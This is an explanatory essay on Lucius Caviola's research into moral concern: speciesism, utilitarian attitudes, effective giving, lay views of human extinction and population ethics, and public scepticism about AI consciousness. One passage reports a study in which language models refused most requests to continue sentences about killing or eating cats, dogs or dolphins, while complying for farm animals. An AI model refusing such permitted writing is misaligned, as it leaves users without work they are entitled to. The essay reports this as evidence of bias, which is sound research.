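# Lucius Caviola's research on digital minds, moral concern and human extinction

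## Who Lucius Caviola is and how he measures moral concern

Lucius Caviola is an experimental psychologist at the University of Cambridge. He studies which beings people think matter morally, how much those beings matter to them, and why people neglect very large problems they claim to care about. He began with animals and charitable giving, and later ran experiments on human extinction and, more recently, the possibility that AI systems have experiences. Nearly all of this is joint work, and he is not the first author of several of the best-known papers.

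Caviola earned his first degree in psychology at Basel. He then did a doctorate at Oxford on moral attitudes toward animals, which Nadira Faber and Julian Savulescu supervised and he finished in 2019. He spent the next four years as a postdoc with the psychologist Joshua Greene at Harvard, and was also a visitor at New York University for part of that time. He then spent two years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. These dates come from his University of Oxford profile. He now describes himself as Assistant Professor in the Social Science of AI at Cambridge, where he directs Cambridge Digital Minds, a research initiative on AI systems that may have minds.

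A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake and not only for its use to others. The moral circle is the set of beings that a person or society cares about in this way. Neither term specifies how much a being matters, so someone can include pigs in their moral circle and still think one human life is worth more than the lives of a hundred pigs. Much of Caviola's early work tries to measure how much people value animals relative to humans and to explain why.

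Caviola usually runs vignette experiments, in which people read a short imagined case and give a verdict, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers write versions of the case that differ in one respect, such as whether the ten patients are humans or pigs, and randomly assign participants to read one of them. If the groups' average answers differ, the changed detail is the likely reason. Researchers can also preregister such a study by publicly posting their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data, which makes it hard to try ten analyses and report only the one that worked. Preregistration doesn't fix the method's own weakness, which is that participants' answers to an imagined dilemma have no consequences for them.

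### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's well-being equally. For years psychologists studied it through trolley dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge into its path. Researchers labelled people who approved of the push "utilitarian", but then found that approval was associated with psychopathic traits, which fit poorly with concern for everyone's well-being.

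In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett, Caviola and four colleagues argued that the dilemmas capture only half of the theory: instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people in order to help more. The other half is impartial beneficence, an equal concern for everyone's good even at great personal sacrifice. The footbridge case barely involves this half, because pushing the bystander requires no sacrifice from the person who pushes, and since everyone involved is a stranger, nobody has to choose between strangers and family.

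To measure both halves, they collected 94 statements, asked eleven moral philosophers (including Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan) to criticise the list, and gave the remaining 77 to 960 online participants. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that people tend to answer alike, they found four clusters. The final scale draws on two of these and has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, for example that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose own have failed, since a person needs only one. The other four concern instrumental harm, for example that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would provide the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

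In ordinary people, the two halves, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, are almost unrelated. The correlation between them, which can range from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relation, was .04 in the first sample and .14 in a second sample of 282. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm, but psychopathy was not reliably related to impartial beneficence (r = .09).

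Two invented respondents, Anna and Ben, show how people with opposite views can get the same score. Anna answers 6 to all five beneficence statements and 2, 2, 1 and 1 to the four about harm. Ben answers 2 to each beneficence statement and 7, 7, 6 and 6 to the harm statements. Both total 36, an average of exactly 4, so they look equally utilitarian if only the total is considered. But Anna thinks she is obliged to give a stranger her kidney and would not torture anyone to stop the bomb, while Ben would accept the torture but feels no obligation to donate. Of the 282 participants, 67 had Anna's pattern, 47 had Ben's, 50 scored high on both sets of statements and 118 scored high on neither.

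Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm are less cleanly separated than this implies. Participants high in impartial beneficence were also somewhat more willing to approve of footbridge-style killings. The correlation was .21 in size, against .32 for instrumental harm, and the difference between the two was not statistically reliable. Trolley answers may therefore carry a little more information about impartial beneficence than the paper's main argument suggests. Kahane and colleagues called the result puzzling and wondered whether their third-person wording was responsible. The separation was clearer in dilemmas about self-sacrifice and impartial giving, where answers correlated at .50 with impartial beneficence and at a negligible .07 with instrumental harm.

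By contrast, among 81 moral philosophers, mostly graduate students, the two halves correlated at .75, presumably because people who accept utilitarianism accept both of its consequences. Recruitment may have inflated the correlation, though. The team deliberately approached centres known for sympathy to utilitarianism and centres known for opposing it, and a sample drawn from both camps will tend to show a strong correlation.

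Mihailov (2021), in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, objected that the beneficence half does not single out utilitarians. Kantian ethics, which rests on duties and respect for persons, also calls for concern for every human being's well-being, so a convinced Kantian could agree with those items. The 2017 paper had already granted that impartiality is necessary for utilitarianism but not sufficient, since someone can share the goal and still accept strict rules about the means. Its sample of philosophers also offers a partial answer to the objection. The 36 consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, scored clearly higher on beneficence than the 22 philosophers who favoured Kantian or other duty-based views. That doesn't refute Mihailov, whose point is about what Kantian theory can accommodate, not how Kantians answer questionnaires. It is probably safest to read a high beneficence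 score as a sign of demanding, impartial altruism, without inferring which moral theory the person holds.

### Animals

All nine statements are about people, but utilitarians since Bentham have counted animals too. Ordinary opinion about animals is far from utilitarian. Speciesism means giving beings different moral worth because of their species, and Singer made the term famous by comparing the practice to racism and sexism. In 2019 Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber published a six-item Speciesism Scale. People rate how much they agree with statements such as that humans may use animals however they want, or that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, which is scored in reverse. A sample of 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6 out of 7, which *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used as its human baseline.

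Singer's comparison has some psychological support. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, report that among 257 participants speciesism correlated with racist attitudes at .32 and with sexist attitudes at .41. It correlated at .42 with social dominance orientation, the belief that stronger groups may rightly dominate weaker ones. These correlations are moderate, and even the largest accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in speciesism. Some of the overlap may arise because a statement about using animals however we want also expresses domination. Someone could reject that statement and still choose to save a human before an animal.

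Kahane and Caviola summarise ten studies, with 4,662 participants, that put animals into the sacrificial dilemmas. In one of them, 918 people read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers developed a vaccine by fatally infecting ten healthy ones of the same species. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average rating was 2.85 for killing ten humans and 4.85 for killing ten pigs. For the humans, 65% said that no number of lives saved could make it right, compared with 25% for the pigs. People seem to apply the same prohibition on killing to pigs as to humans, only in a much weaker form. These answers don't fit very well with "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", an idea that Robert Nozick floated and several philosophers have taken to be common sense.

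The pattern was the same when participants could give real money. Caviola's team told 208 Oxford students about a planned university project that would run painful experiments on 50 subjects to help thousands of the same species. Students who thought the subjects were human infants gave an average of 52 pence of their £3 fee to a campaign against the project, compared with 21 pence among those who thought the subjects were young pigs. The team explained afterwards that the project was fictional.

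*Humans First* (2022), by Caviola, Stefan Schubert, Kahane and Faber, tested whether people favour humans because they credit them with richer minds. In the dilemmas, which Jotautaitė and colleagues describe and later reused, 296 American participants considered two individuals dying of the same illness, with medicine for only one. Each was a human or a chimpanzee with high or low cognitive capacity. The description held their capacity to suffer constant and stated that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had identical cognitive capacities. Participants favoured the human in all four cross-species pairings. If richer minds explained this preference, it would have disappeared when the capacities matched and reversed when the chimpanzee was more capable. Between two humans or two chimpanzees, participants leaned only weakly towards the more capable one.

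Participants seem to have believed that the chimpanzees were so clever. In a separate vaccine study, 103 people rated them as more capable than a group of severely impaired humans, and still judged killing the humans far worse (3.64 against 6.72, where lower is worse). The capacity to suffer doesn't explain the preference for humans either. Another 203 people thought it worse to sacrifice patients in a persistent vegetative state, who could no longer feel anything, than puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain (3.10 against 3.80). Participants did protect an animal more when they saw more mental capacities in it, but Kahane and Caviola conclude that this effect is too small to explain the whole gap in how people treat humans and animals.

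The preference for humans over animals seems to grow with age. In 2021 Matti Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Paul Bloom gave the same dilemmas to 249 American children, aged roughly five to nine, and 224 adults. Two boats are sinking, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs, and only one can be saved. Of the adults, 61% saved one human over 100 dogs, and more than 77% saved one human over 100 pigs. Of the children, 71% saved the 100 dogs and 53% the 100 pigs, and 35% chose a single dog over a single human. The children rated the minds of humans and animals much as the adults did, so their choices can't be explained simply by not knowing that people are cleverer than dogs. Researchers have since replicated the difference in Poland, according to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*.

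Kahane and Caviola suspect that older children notice the conflict between caring about animals and eating them, and resolve it by caring less. This is plausible, but the boat study can't confirm it because it didn't follow the same children as they grew up. Some of the difference between age groups might be a difference between generations.

### Language models

Language models learn from text written mostly by adults, but they reproduce the adult pattern only partly, according to *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature Communications* paper with David Brewster and Thilo Hagendorff. The researchers compiled 1,009 first-person remarks, such as praise for a new pigskin jacket, which a model generated and people checked. They then asked 18 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama,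 DeepSeek and Grok, whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classed 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 37% as wrong. Their moral judgments followed Western custom, condemning 54% of the remarks about fur and 32% of those about food.

The models' results on tests designed for humans were mixed. They scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on the Speciesism Scale, below the human average. In the sinking-boat dilemmas, they nearly always saved the human, even over 100 animals, a stronger preference than adults showed. But when a human and a chimpanzee had equal cognitive capacity, no model favored either, and six of eight chose a cleverer chimpanzee over a less capable human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh cognitive capacity, whereas people weigh species.

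That reading calls for caution, and the paper lists most of the reasons. The chimpanzee dilemmas highlight capacity, and a model might respond to any feature a prompt highlights. The questionnaires are probably in the training data. The first-person remarks may also make a model more likely to side with the user, so politeness could explain some of the missing condemnation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

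I think the most telling result would be one that capacity cannot explain, and the result of the writing task comes close.

The researchers asked models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models complied in 54.9% of cases on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused in 78.7% when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. Pigs are not obviously less cognitively capable than cats, so respect for cognitive capacity does not explain the difference.

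### Is favouring humans a bias?

These studies show whom people favour. Calling that preference a bias is a further claim, which some philosophers reject. *The Speciesism Debate* recounts Bernard Williams's view that being human is itself morally relevant. If so, preferring humans needs no further justification. Shelly Kagan has entertained, without fully endorsing, a view he calls personism, on which being a person matters rather than being human. One version also gives weight to whether a being could have been a person. That would justify saving a severely impaired human before an equally limited chimpanzee. It fits less well with the other matched pair in *Humans First*, where participants still chose the human over a chimpanzee with the same high capacities.

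Humans also usually live longer, and other people may depend on them, so Jotautaitė and colleagues accept that choosing to save the human in a sinking-boat dilemma need not be speciesist.

Kahane and Caviola doubt that mere species membership could matter morally, and they note that the preference for humans is associated with unflattering attitudes, such as a preference for group dominance. Still, they think it is too early to debunk the preference entirely. They conclude only that, with the biases removed, the difference in status between humans and animals would be considerably smaller. Even this conclusion relies on the premise that Williams denies. Experiments can show that species influences people's judgements, but they can't settle whether it should.

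### Ineffective giving

Beings well inside the moral circle often get less help than they could. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024), which Caviola wrote with Stefan Schubert, examines why. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good, and Schubert and Caviola give two reasons why so few donors give this way. Donors tend to treat charity as a matter of personal attachment, and give to causes that have touched their own lives or to people nearby. They also hold mistaken beliefs about what works, so even those who want to do the most good often fail to.

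One of those mistakes is greatly underestimating how much charities differ in effectiveness. In a 2020 study, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues asked how much more good the most effective charities for the global poor do than average ones. Lay people's typical answer was 1.5 times as much, while experts said about 100 times. The experts' figure is only an estimate, but even if it were ten times too high, the lay answer would still be far too low. A donor who believes the difference is only 1.5 times has little reason to look beyond a charity they already like.

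Caviola and Greene built the donation platform Giving Multiplier to address the first problem, donors' attachment to a favourite charity. Donors choose their favourite and a highly effective charity from a list, then split their gift between the two as they please. The platform adds a matching contribution that grows with the share going to the effective charity. In experiments they published in 2023, the option to split raised donations to effective charities by 76%. According to Caviola, the platform has since raised over $6 million. Part of that went to donors' favourite charities, and some donors would have supported the effective charities anyway, so the experiments are better evidence that the method redirects money than the total is.

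## How people judge human extinction and the value of future people

Most charity helps people who are already alive. Preventing human extinction would also allow later generations to exist, and people disagree about how much that matters. Philosophers use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Caviola's studies of existential risk deal mainly with extinction.

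### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. He expected most people to choose the first difference, since it includes almost all the deaths, but he thought the second was far greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for a very long time. If 1% survived, they could rebuild and have descendants throughout that time, but if nobody survived, that entire future would be lost.

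Besides a long future, this argument requires that the future be worth having and that it matter if people who could have lived never do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who accepts both premises, has given what he calls a conservative estimate that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, over a million times the number alive today.

### The 2019 extinction study

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. The researchers replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and everyone dying last then said whether the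 difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Only 23% of the British participants who read this plain version did so. Parfit had correctly predicted the majority view, even though the change to 80% should have favoured his own, because the last step to extinction then includes a fifth of all the deaths instead of a hundredth. Still, in a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and on average participants felt strongly that humanity should prevent it.

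Other participants read one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, which the researchers chose because their disappearance would hardly affect humans. In another, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. A third version kept the human deaths and added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and none if everyone died. The last described that future as very long and better than today in every way, with no war, crime or depression. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

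| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die (plain version) | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, with a very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

The Oxford students read only the plain version and the one with the very good future, and the shares were 37% and 77%.

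Schubert and colleagues attribute the low figures to people focusing on the victims and overlooking the long-term future. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will see four times as many deaths between 0% and 80% as between 80% and 100%, and will judge the first difference to be greater. If this is right, more people should find extinction uniquely bad when they feel less for the victims, which the zebra version tests by relying on speciesism, or when nobody dies, which the sterility version tests. Both versions raised the share in Britain. In the United States, the zebra version also raised it, but the effect of the sterility version just missed statistical significance. The reminder tests whether people overlook the long-term future until someone mentions it.

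The zebra and sterility versions do not isolate immediate harm perfectly. People are used to thinking of wild animals as species to conserve, so they might care more about the survival of the species than about individual zebras. Universal sterility would also harm living people, since the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to run the hospitals. The reminder has neither problem, but it comes close to revealing which consideration the researchers have in mind, and some participants may have given the answer they thought was wanted.

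The percentages also leave out people who gave a different ranking, who made up between 10% and 22% of each British group. Excluding them doesn't matter much. If they are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures are 19% for the plain version, 67% for the very good future, and about 39% for each of the other three.

### Oversight or considered view?

Participants may not have overlooked anything. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who never exist are not worse off for never existing. Someone who accepts this can think about the distant future at length and still conclude that extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills.

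The strict form of this view fits the results poorly. A reminder about the future doubled the share in both countries, and describing that future as very good raised it further. Neither should influence people who think that merely possible lives don't count.

The results better fit a milder view, that possible people count for something but less than actual people. On that view, a long and blissful future could outweigh the deaths of 80% of humanity where an ordinary future would not. Half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad after the reminder. The version with the very good future also mentioned that all human knowledge and culture would be lost, so some of the participants it persuaded may have cared about that loss rather than about the people who would never be born.

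Participants may also have cared about future people without expecting the future to be very good. In the preliminary survey, the average American expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse (r = .51).

Schubert and colleagues don't treat the 23% from the plain version as people's considered opinion. They point out that participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is suggestive, but because it compares different people, it doesn't show that any one person would change their mind by thinking for longer.

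The researchers also surveyed 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may motivate people to work on existential risk. But involvement in the cause could easily have led people to the judgement instead, since the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to existential risk, where many had probably already met Parfit's argument.

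### Is it good to create happy people?

The 2019 experiments could only test indirectly whether participants think possible people count morally. This question belongs to population ethics, the study of how to value populations that differ in size, in welfare or in who exists. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans about it directly in the nine experiments of *Population ethical intuitions* (2022).

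Many philosophers share the intuition of neutrality. In Jan Narveson's slogan, we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". They often combine this with an asymmetry, in which creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral.

The participants accepted neither idea. They learned a scale of welfare from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (feeling neither good nor bad) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable). Then 157 of them considered a world of a million people at 0 and rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding a person at +100 and 3.08 for adding a person at −100. These are almost equally far from the midpoint of 4, so on average, participants saw adding a happy person as about as good as adding a miserable one was bad.

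A second experiment, with 369 people, produced the same symmetry. The ratings were more extreme when the world was empty beforehand (5.64 and 2.38) than when it already held ten billion people (4.74 and 3.14). Fewer than 2% said that they couldn't answer or that the question made no sense.

This makes it harder to attribute the 2019 results to a settled view that possible people don't count. But Caviola and colleagues asked only which world was better, and adding one person to an imaginary world requires no sacrifice from anyone. People might well approve of new happy lives and still put the living first whenever the two conflict.

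### Happiness against suffering

How bad extinction would be also depends on how much suffering the future would contain and how heavily that suffering counts. Caviola and colleagues described to participants a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. They asked participants what percentage would have to be happy for this world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one.

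Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in a later experiment the researchers described mild happiness and mild suffering and stated that the two were exactly equal in intensity. The average answer fell to 62%. Differences in intensity probably explain some of the original imbalance, but participants also seem to give suffering extra weight. Not all of them do, since the most common answer was 51%, the lowest whole percentage at which happy people are the majority.

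Someone who requires three happy people to outweigh each unhappy one, and who expects the future to look much like the present, could doubt that a long future would be so good, even while giving possible people full weight.

The extra weight on suffering disappeared when participants rated adding a single person. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a whole population differently from a change to a population, but they did not test this.

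### Total or average welfare

Parfit's argument also relies on adding up the value of lives. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, and averagism ranks them by the mean. Both have implications that many people reject. Totalism leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of blissful people, some vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Under averagism, it can be right to add people who suffer.

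Caviola and colleagues tested that last implication with a numerical example. Civilisation A has 1,000 people at −100. Civilisation B has the same 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90.

- A has a total of −100,000 and an average of −100.
- B has a total of −190,000 and an average of −95.

B contains all the suffering in A, plus a thousand more people in near-maximal agony, but its average is better. Participants leaned towards B. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for the better average) to 7 (strong preference for the better total), their mean rating was 3.30 when told to follow their gut reaction and 3.65 when told to reflect. When the extra people were at −10, which lifts the average to −55, participants preferred adding them much more strongly (2.27 and 2.46).

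However, when the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to come into existence if they suffer less than the current average, participants typically said it is bad. People seem to compare the two civilisations as wholes and notice that B looks slightly less terrible, but miss that B is just A with more suffering people added.

Participants did care about total happiness in other cases. They preferred 100,000 people at a happiness level of +90 to 1,000 people at +100. When the larger population was at +70, they were roughly indifferent. When it was at +50, they chose the smaller, happier population even if the larger one had a billion people.

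When everyone was equally happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. The researchers had ruled out crowding and scarce resources, but some participants mentioned them anyway.

This result is weaker evidence against an argument that depends on 10<sup>16</sup> future lives than it first appears, because the civilisations in the experiment all lasted for millions of years and differed only in how many people lived at once. Parfit was mainly concerned with how long humanity lasts. Someone could think a million people at a time is plenty and still want a very large number of generations.

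### How much priority extinction gets

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how bad extinction would be and what society should do about it. In three surveys, two American and one Chinese, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Fewer than 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

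The people surveyed did not think human extinction was especially unlikely. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, though the difference between the countries was not statistically reliable. In a separate survey of 80 experts, the median was 6%. In one American sample, 92% believed humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

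Even so, when 251 Americans ranked eight issues, they put human extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. In an earlier American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority, but that question mentioned no competing issues. On another question, the same sample's median answer was that the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before it deserved top priority.

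Neglect of future generations can't fully explain this ranking. About eight billion people are alive, so a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), before counting anyone unborn. A person who cared only about the living could therefore still argue for putting extinction near the top, provided they also believed that money could reduce the risk by a useful amount. Coleman and colleagues did not ask about that belief in detail, and it may explain much of the gap.

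Researchers ran two experiments to try to change people's priorities. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. When asked the same about human extinction, this group set a median threshold of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. The city question made no reliable difference to how people divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

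The second experiment gave half of 568 participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most of the trained participants could apply it in practice problems, but their priorities were nearly the same as those of the untrained group (−0.69 and −0.68). The training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, which the researchers had not expected.

Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed. The two untrained groups give some reason to doubt this. The researchers surveyed both groups, all Americans, two months apart, but one averaged 0.54 and the other −0.68. Participants in the first experiment had just considered a risk that would kill everyone on Earth, while those in the second had first estimated how likely extinction was. Such differences in wording or order may have affected people's answers more than either intervention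 did.

### Whether one person can make a difference

Americans thought governments had far more power to reduce the risk of extinction than ordinary citizens did (5.78 against 3.04 on a seven-point scale). They are surely right, but people may also underestimate what individuals contribute. If a million people each gave up £10 and together prevented £20 million of damage, the benefit would be twice the cost, both for the group and for each member, who would prevent £20 of damage. Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024), in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*, found that people often judge the group's action worthwhile but not the individual's, even when the ratio of benefit to cost is the same.

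They attribute this to scale. A £20 contribution seems negligible next to a £20 million problem, while the £10 it costs still feels like £10. The same pattern appeared when participants decided how other people should spend their bonus payments, so selfishness, the usual explanation for people's failure to cooperate, does not seem to account for it. The pattern also appeared among children, elected policymakers, and lawyers and judges.

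An expanded version, apparently *Does One Person Make a Difference?*, came out in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in 2026, with 13 experiments and 8,402 participants. One person's action can reasonably seem pointless when, for instance, nothing happens until thousands join in, so several of the new experiments used cases in which each additional person achieves less than the one before. A person acting alone then achieves more for the same contribution than the average member of a crowd, but participants still found the crowd's action more worthwhile. If people reason about extinction in the same way, even someone who agrees with Parfit might see little point in personally doing anything about it.

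### The cost of crying wolf

Experts can help by warning others of a possible catastrophe, but even a justified warning may look foolish if the catastrophe doesn't happen. One with a 5% chance won't happen 95% of the time. In the preprint *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues report ten studies with 5,342 participants. They found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they fear blame for being wrong.

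In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On average, participants leaned towards warning whether their names would be public or they would remain anonymous. Those whose names would be public were less willing to warn (4.56 against 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7) and more worried about being blamed (4.12 against 2.90).

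Another study compared a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected deaths are almost the same, but participants were more willing to pay a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when warning about the unlikely storm (3.67 versus 3.24). Elected local officials in the United States showed a similar preference when the risk was a loss of public revenue. 500 AI researchers also expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely, severe risk from AI than about a likely, smaller one.

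These answers are about imagined situations, and the differences are modest. But the fear of blame seems well founded. People, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning was less justified when the danger didn't occur, even though the warner could not have known it wouldn't. They were more forgiving when the warner had said from the start how unlikely the danger was.

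## How the public judges AI consciousness and moral status

People disagree about whether AI systems can feel pain, while nobody doubts that any future people will be able to. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, meaning that it has subjective experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many ethical theories require one or the other for moral status, so public concern for AI may depend heavily on whether people think it is conscious or sentient.

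### Emma, the colleague from 2100

In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* (2025), Ali Ladak and Caviola tested what it would take to convince people that an AI is conscious. The paper reports one main and four supplementary experiments, all preregistered, with 3,455 participants in total. Caviola described one of these experiments, with over 1,000 Americans, in the PRISM podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?* The ratings below are approximate because he gave them in conversation.

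Participants imagined working for a company in 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on an hour-long video call. She is warm and a little shy, then opens up about her life and dreams. They learn only afterwards that Emma is an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human. Participants then rated Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human from 0 to 100 on how far each has "real feelings". Emma scored barely higher than ChatGPT, which scored about 10. The human scored close to 100, the chimpanzee a little lower and the ant about 45.

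That was the first of six versions, each read by a different, randomly chosen group. The next four each kept the earlier details and added another:

| What participants learned about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She looks and behaves like a human | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| They talk to her every day for a year and form a strong bond | A little higher, still below the ant |
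| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below the ant |
| She has a robotic body that looks and moves like a human's | Level with the ant |
| She used to be human, and chips gradually replaced her brain | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

In the last version, Emma is a childhood friend of the participant who chooses to have surgery that replaces her neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaces, and at every step she confirms that she feels the same. This version had the largest effect, but it's hard to say why. Some participants may have reasoned that Emma was certainly conscious before the operation and that replacing one more neuron was unlikely to change that. But her biological body or her shared childhood with the participant could also have raised the rating.

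The cumulative design makes the other effects hard to compare too. The body, for instance, added little to a system that already had a copied brain and the endorsement of every expert, but it might add more to an ordinary chatbot.

Expert agreement had only a weak effect, even though the researchers told participants to assume that philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers all agreed that Emma definitely had real feelings. Either participants trusted their own judgement over the experts' or they couldn't take the premise seriously.

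The ratings are also ambiguous. Someone who gives the ant 45 might be unsure whether ants feel anything, or might be certain that they have faint feelings. Likewise, a low average for Emma could reflect doubt that she has feelings or a belief that her feelings are weak.

Scepticism about Emma resembles speciesism in that people treat beings with similar abilities differently. But participants in the chimpanzee dilemmas could accept that an animal had a rich mind and still save the human, whereas those judging Emma mostly doubted that Emma had a mind at all. Evidence could in principle change that doubt more easily than it could change a preference for one's own species.

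### A low average and a wide spread

Suppose 100 people rate Emma and the average is 45. They might all be unsure and have answered 45. Or 55 might have answered 0 and 45 answered 100, in which case nearly half think deleting Emma is like killing a colleague and the rest think it is no worse than deleting a file.

Ladak and Caviola found that many participants gave the more advanced systems very low ratings, while others gave them very high ones. They therefore expect public views to diverge sharply as AI becomes more human-like. The average rating is a poor guide to how a society would react, because a large minority that takes Emma's feelings seriously could campaign for her protection even if the average stayed low.

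Differing answers about an imaginary colleague don't amount to political polarisation, in which people care about an issue and sort themselves into opposing camps. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) suggests that polarisation might develop if some people form emotional bonds with AI and come to see it as conscious, while others find the idea absurd. In a 2026 book chapter, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, Caviola argues that such disagreement would be hard to resolve, partly because consciousness is difficult to measure and partly because people's emotional and economic interests conflict.

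### Any consciousness, or how much?

Other surveys seem to show a much less sceptical public. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2023) surveyed 300 Americans and found that 67% attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. Colombatto told the University of Waterloo that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

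That goes further than the 67% supports. As Caviola pointed out to PRISM, someone who is even slightly unsure whether ChatGPT is conscious will rate it a little above 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. The 67% includes these people as well as anyone who is sure that ChatGPT is conscious.

The finding is compatible with Ladak and Caviola's average of about 10 for ChatGPT. If 67 out of 100 people answered 15 and the other 33 answered 0, two-thirds would have attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT and the average would still be about 10. These numbers are invented, and the two studies used different questions, but the example shows that most people could attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT, but very little. A rating of 15 is also hard to interpret without ratings for other beings, and it looks very low next to a rating of 45 for an ant.

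A third figure comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's 2021 and 2023 waves, which had 3,500 participants in nationally representative samples. According to the Sentience Institute, the research organisation behind the survey, one in five American adults in 2023 believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something would count towards Colombatto and Fleming's 67% but presumably not towards this fifth, because thinking that an AI might be sentient is not the same as believing that it is.

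Wording probably explains most of the gap between 67% and 20%. Sentience is narrower than consciousness, which should lower the AIMS figure. But "some AI systems" covers more than ChatGPT, including any secret system a respondent imagines a company has, which should raise it.

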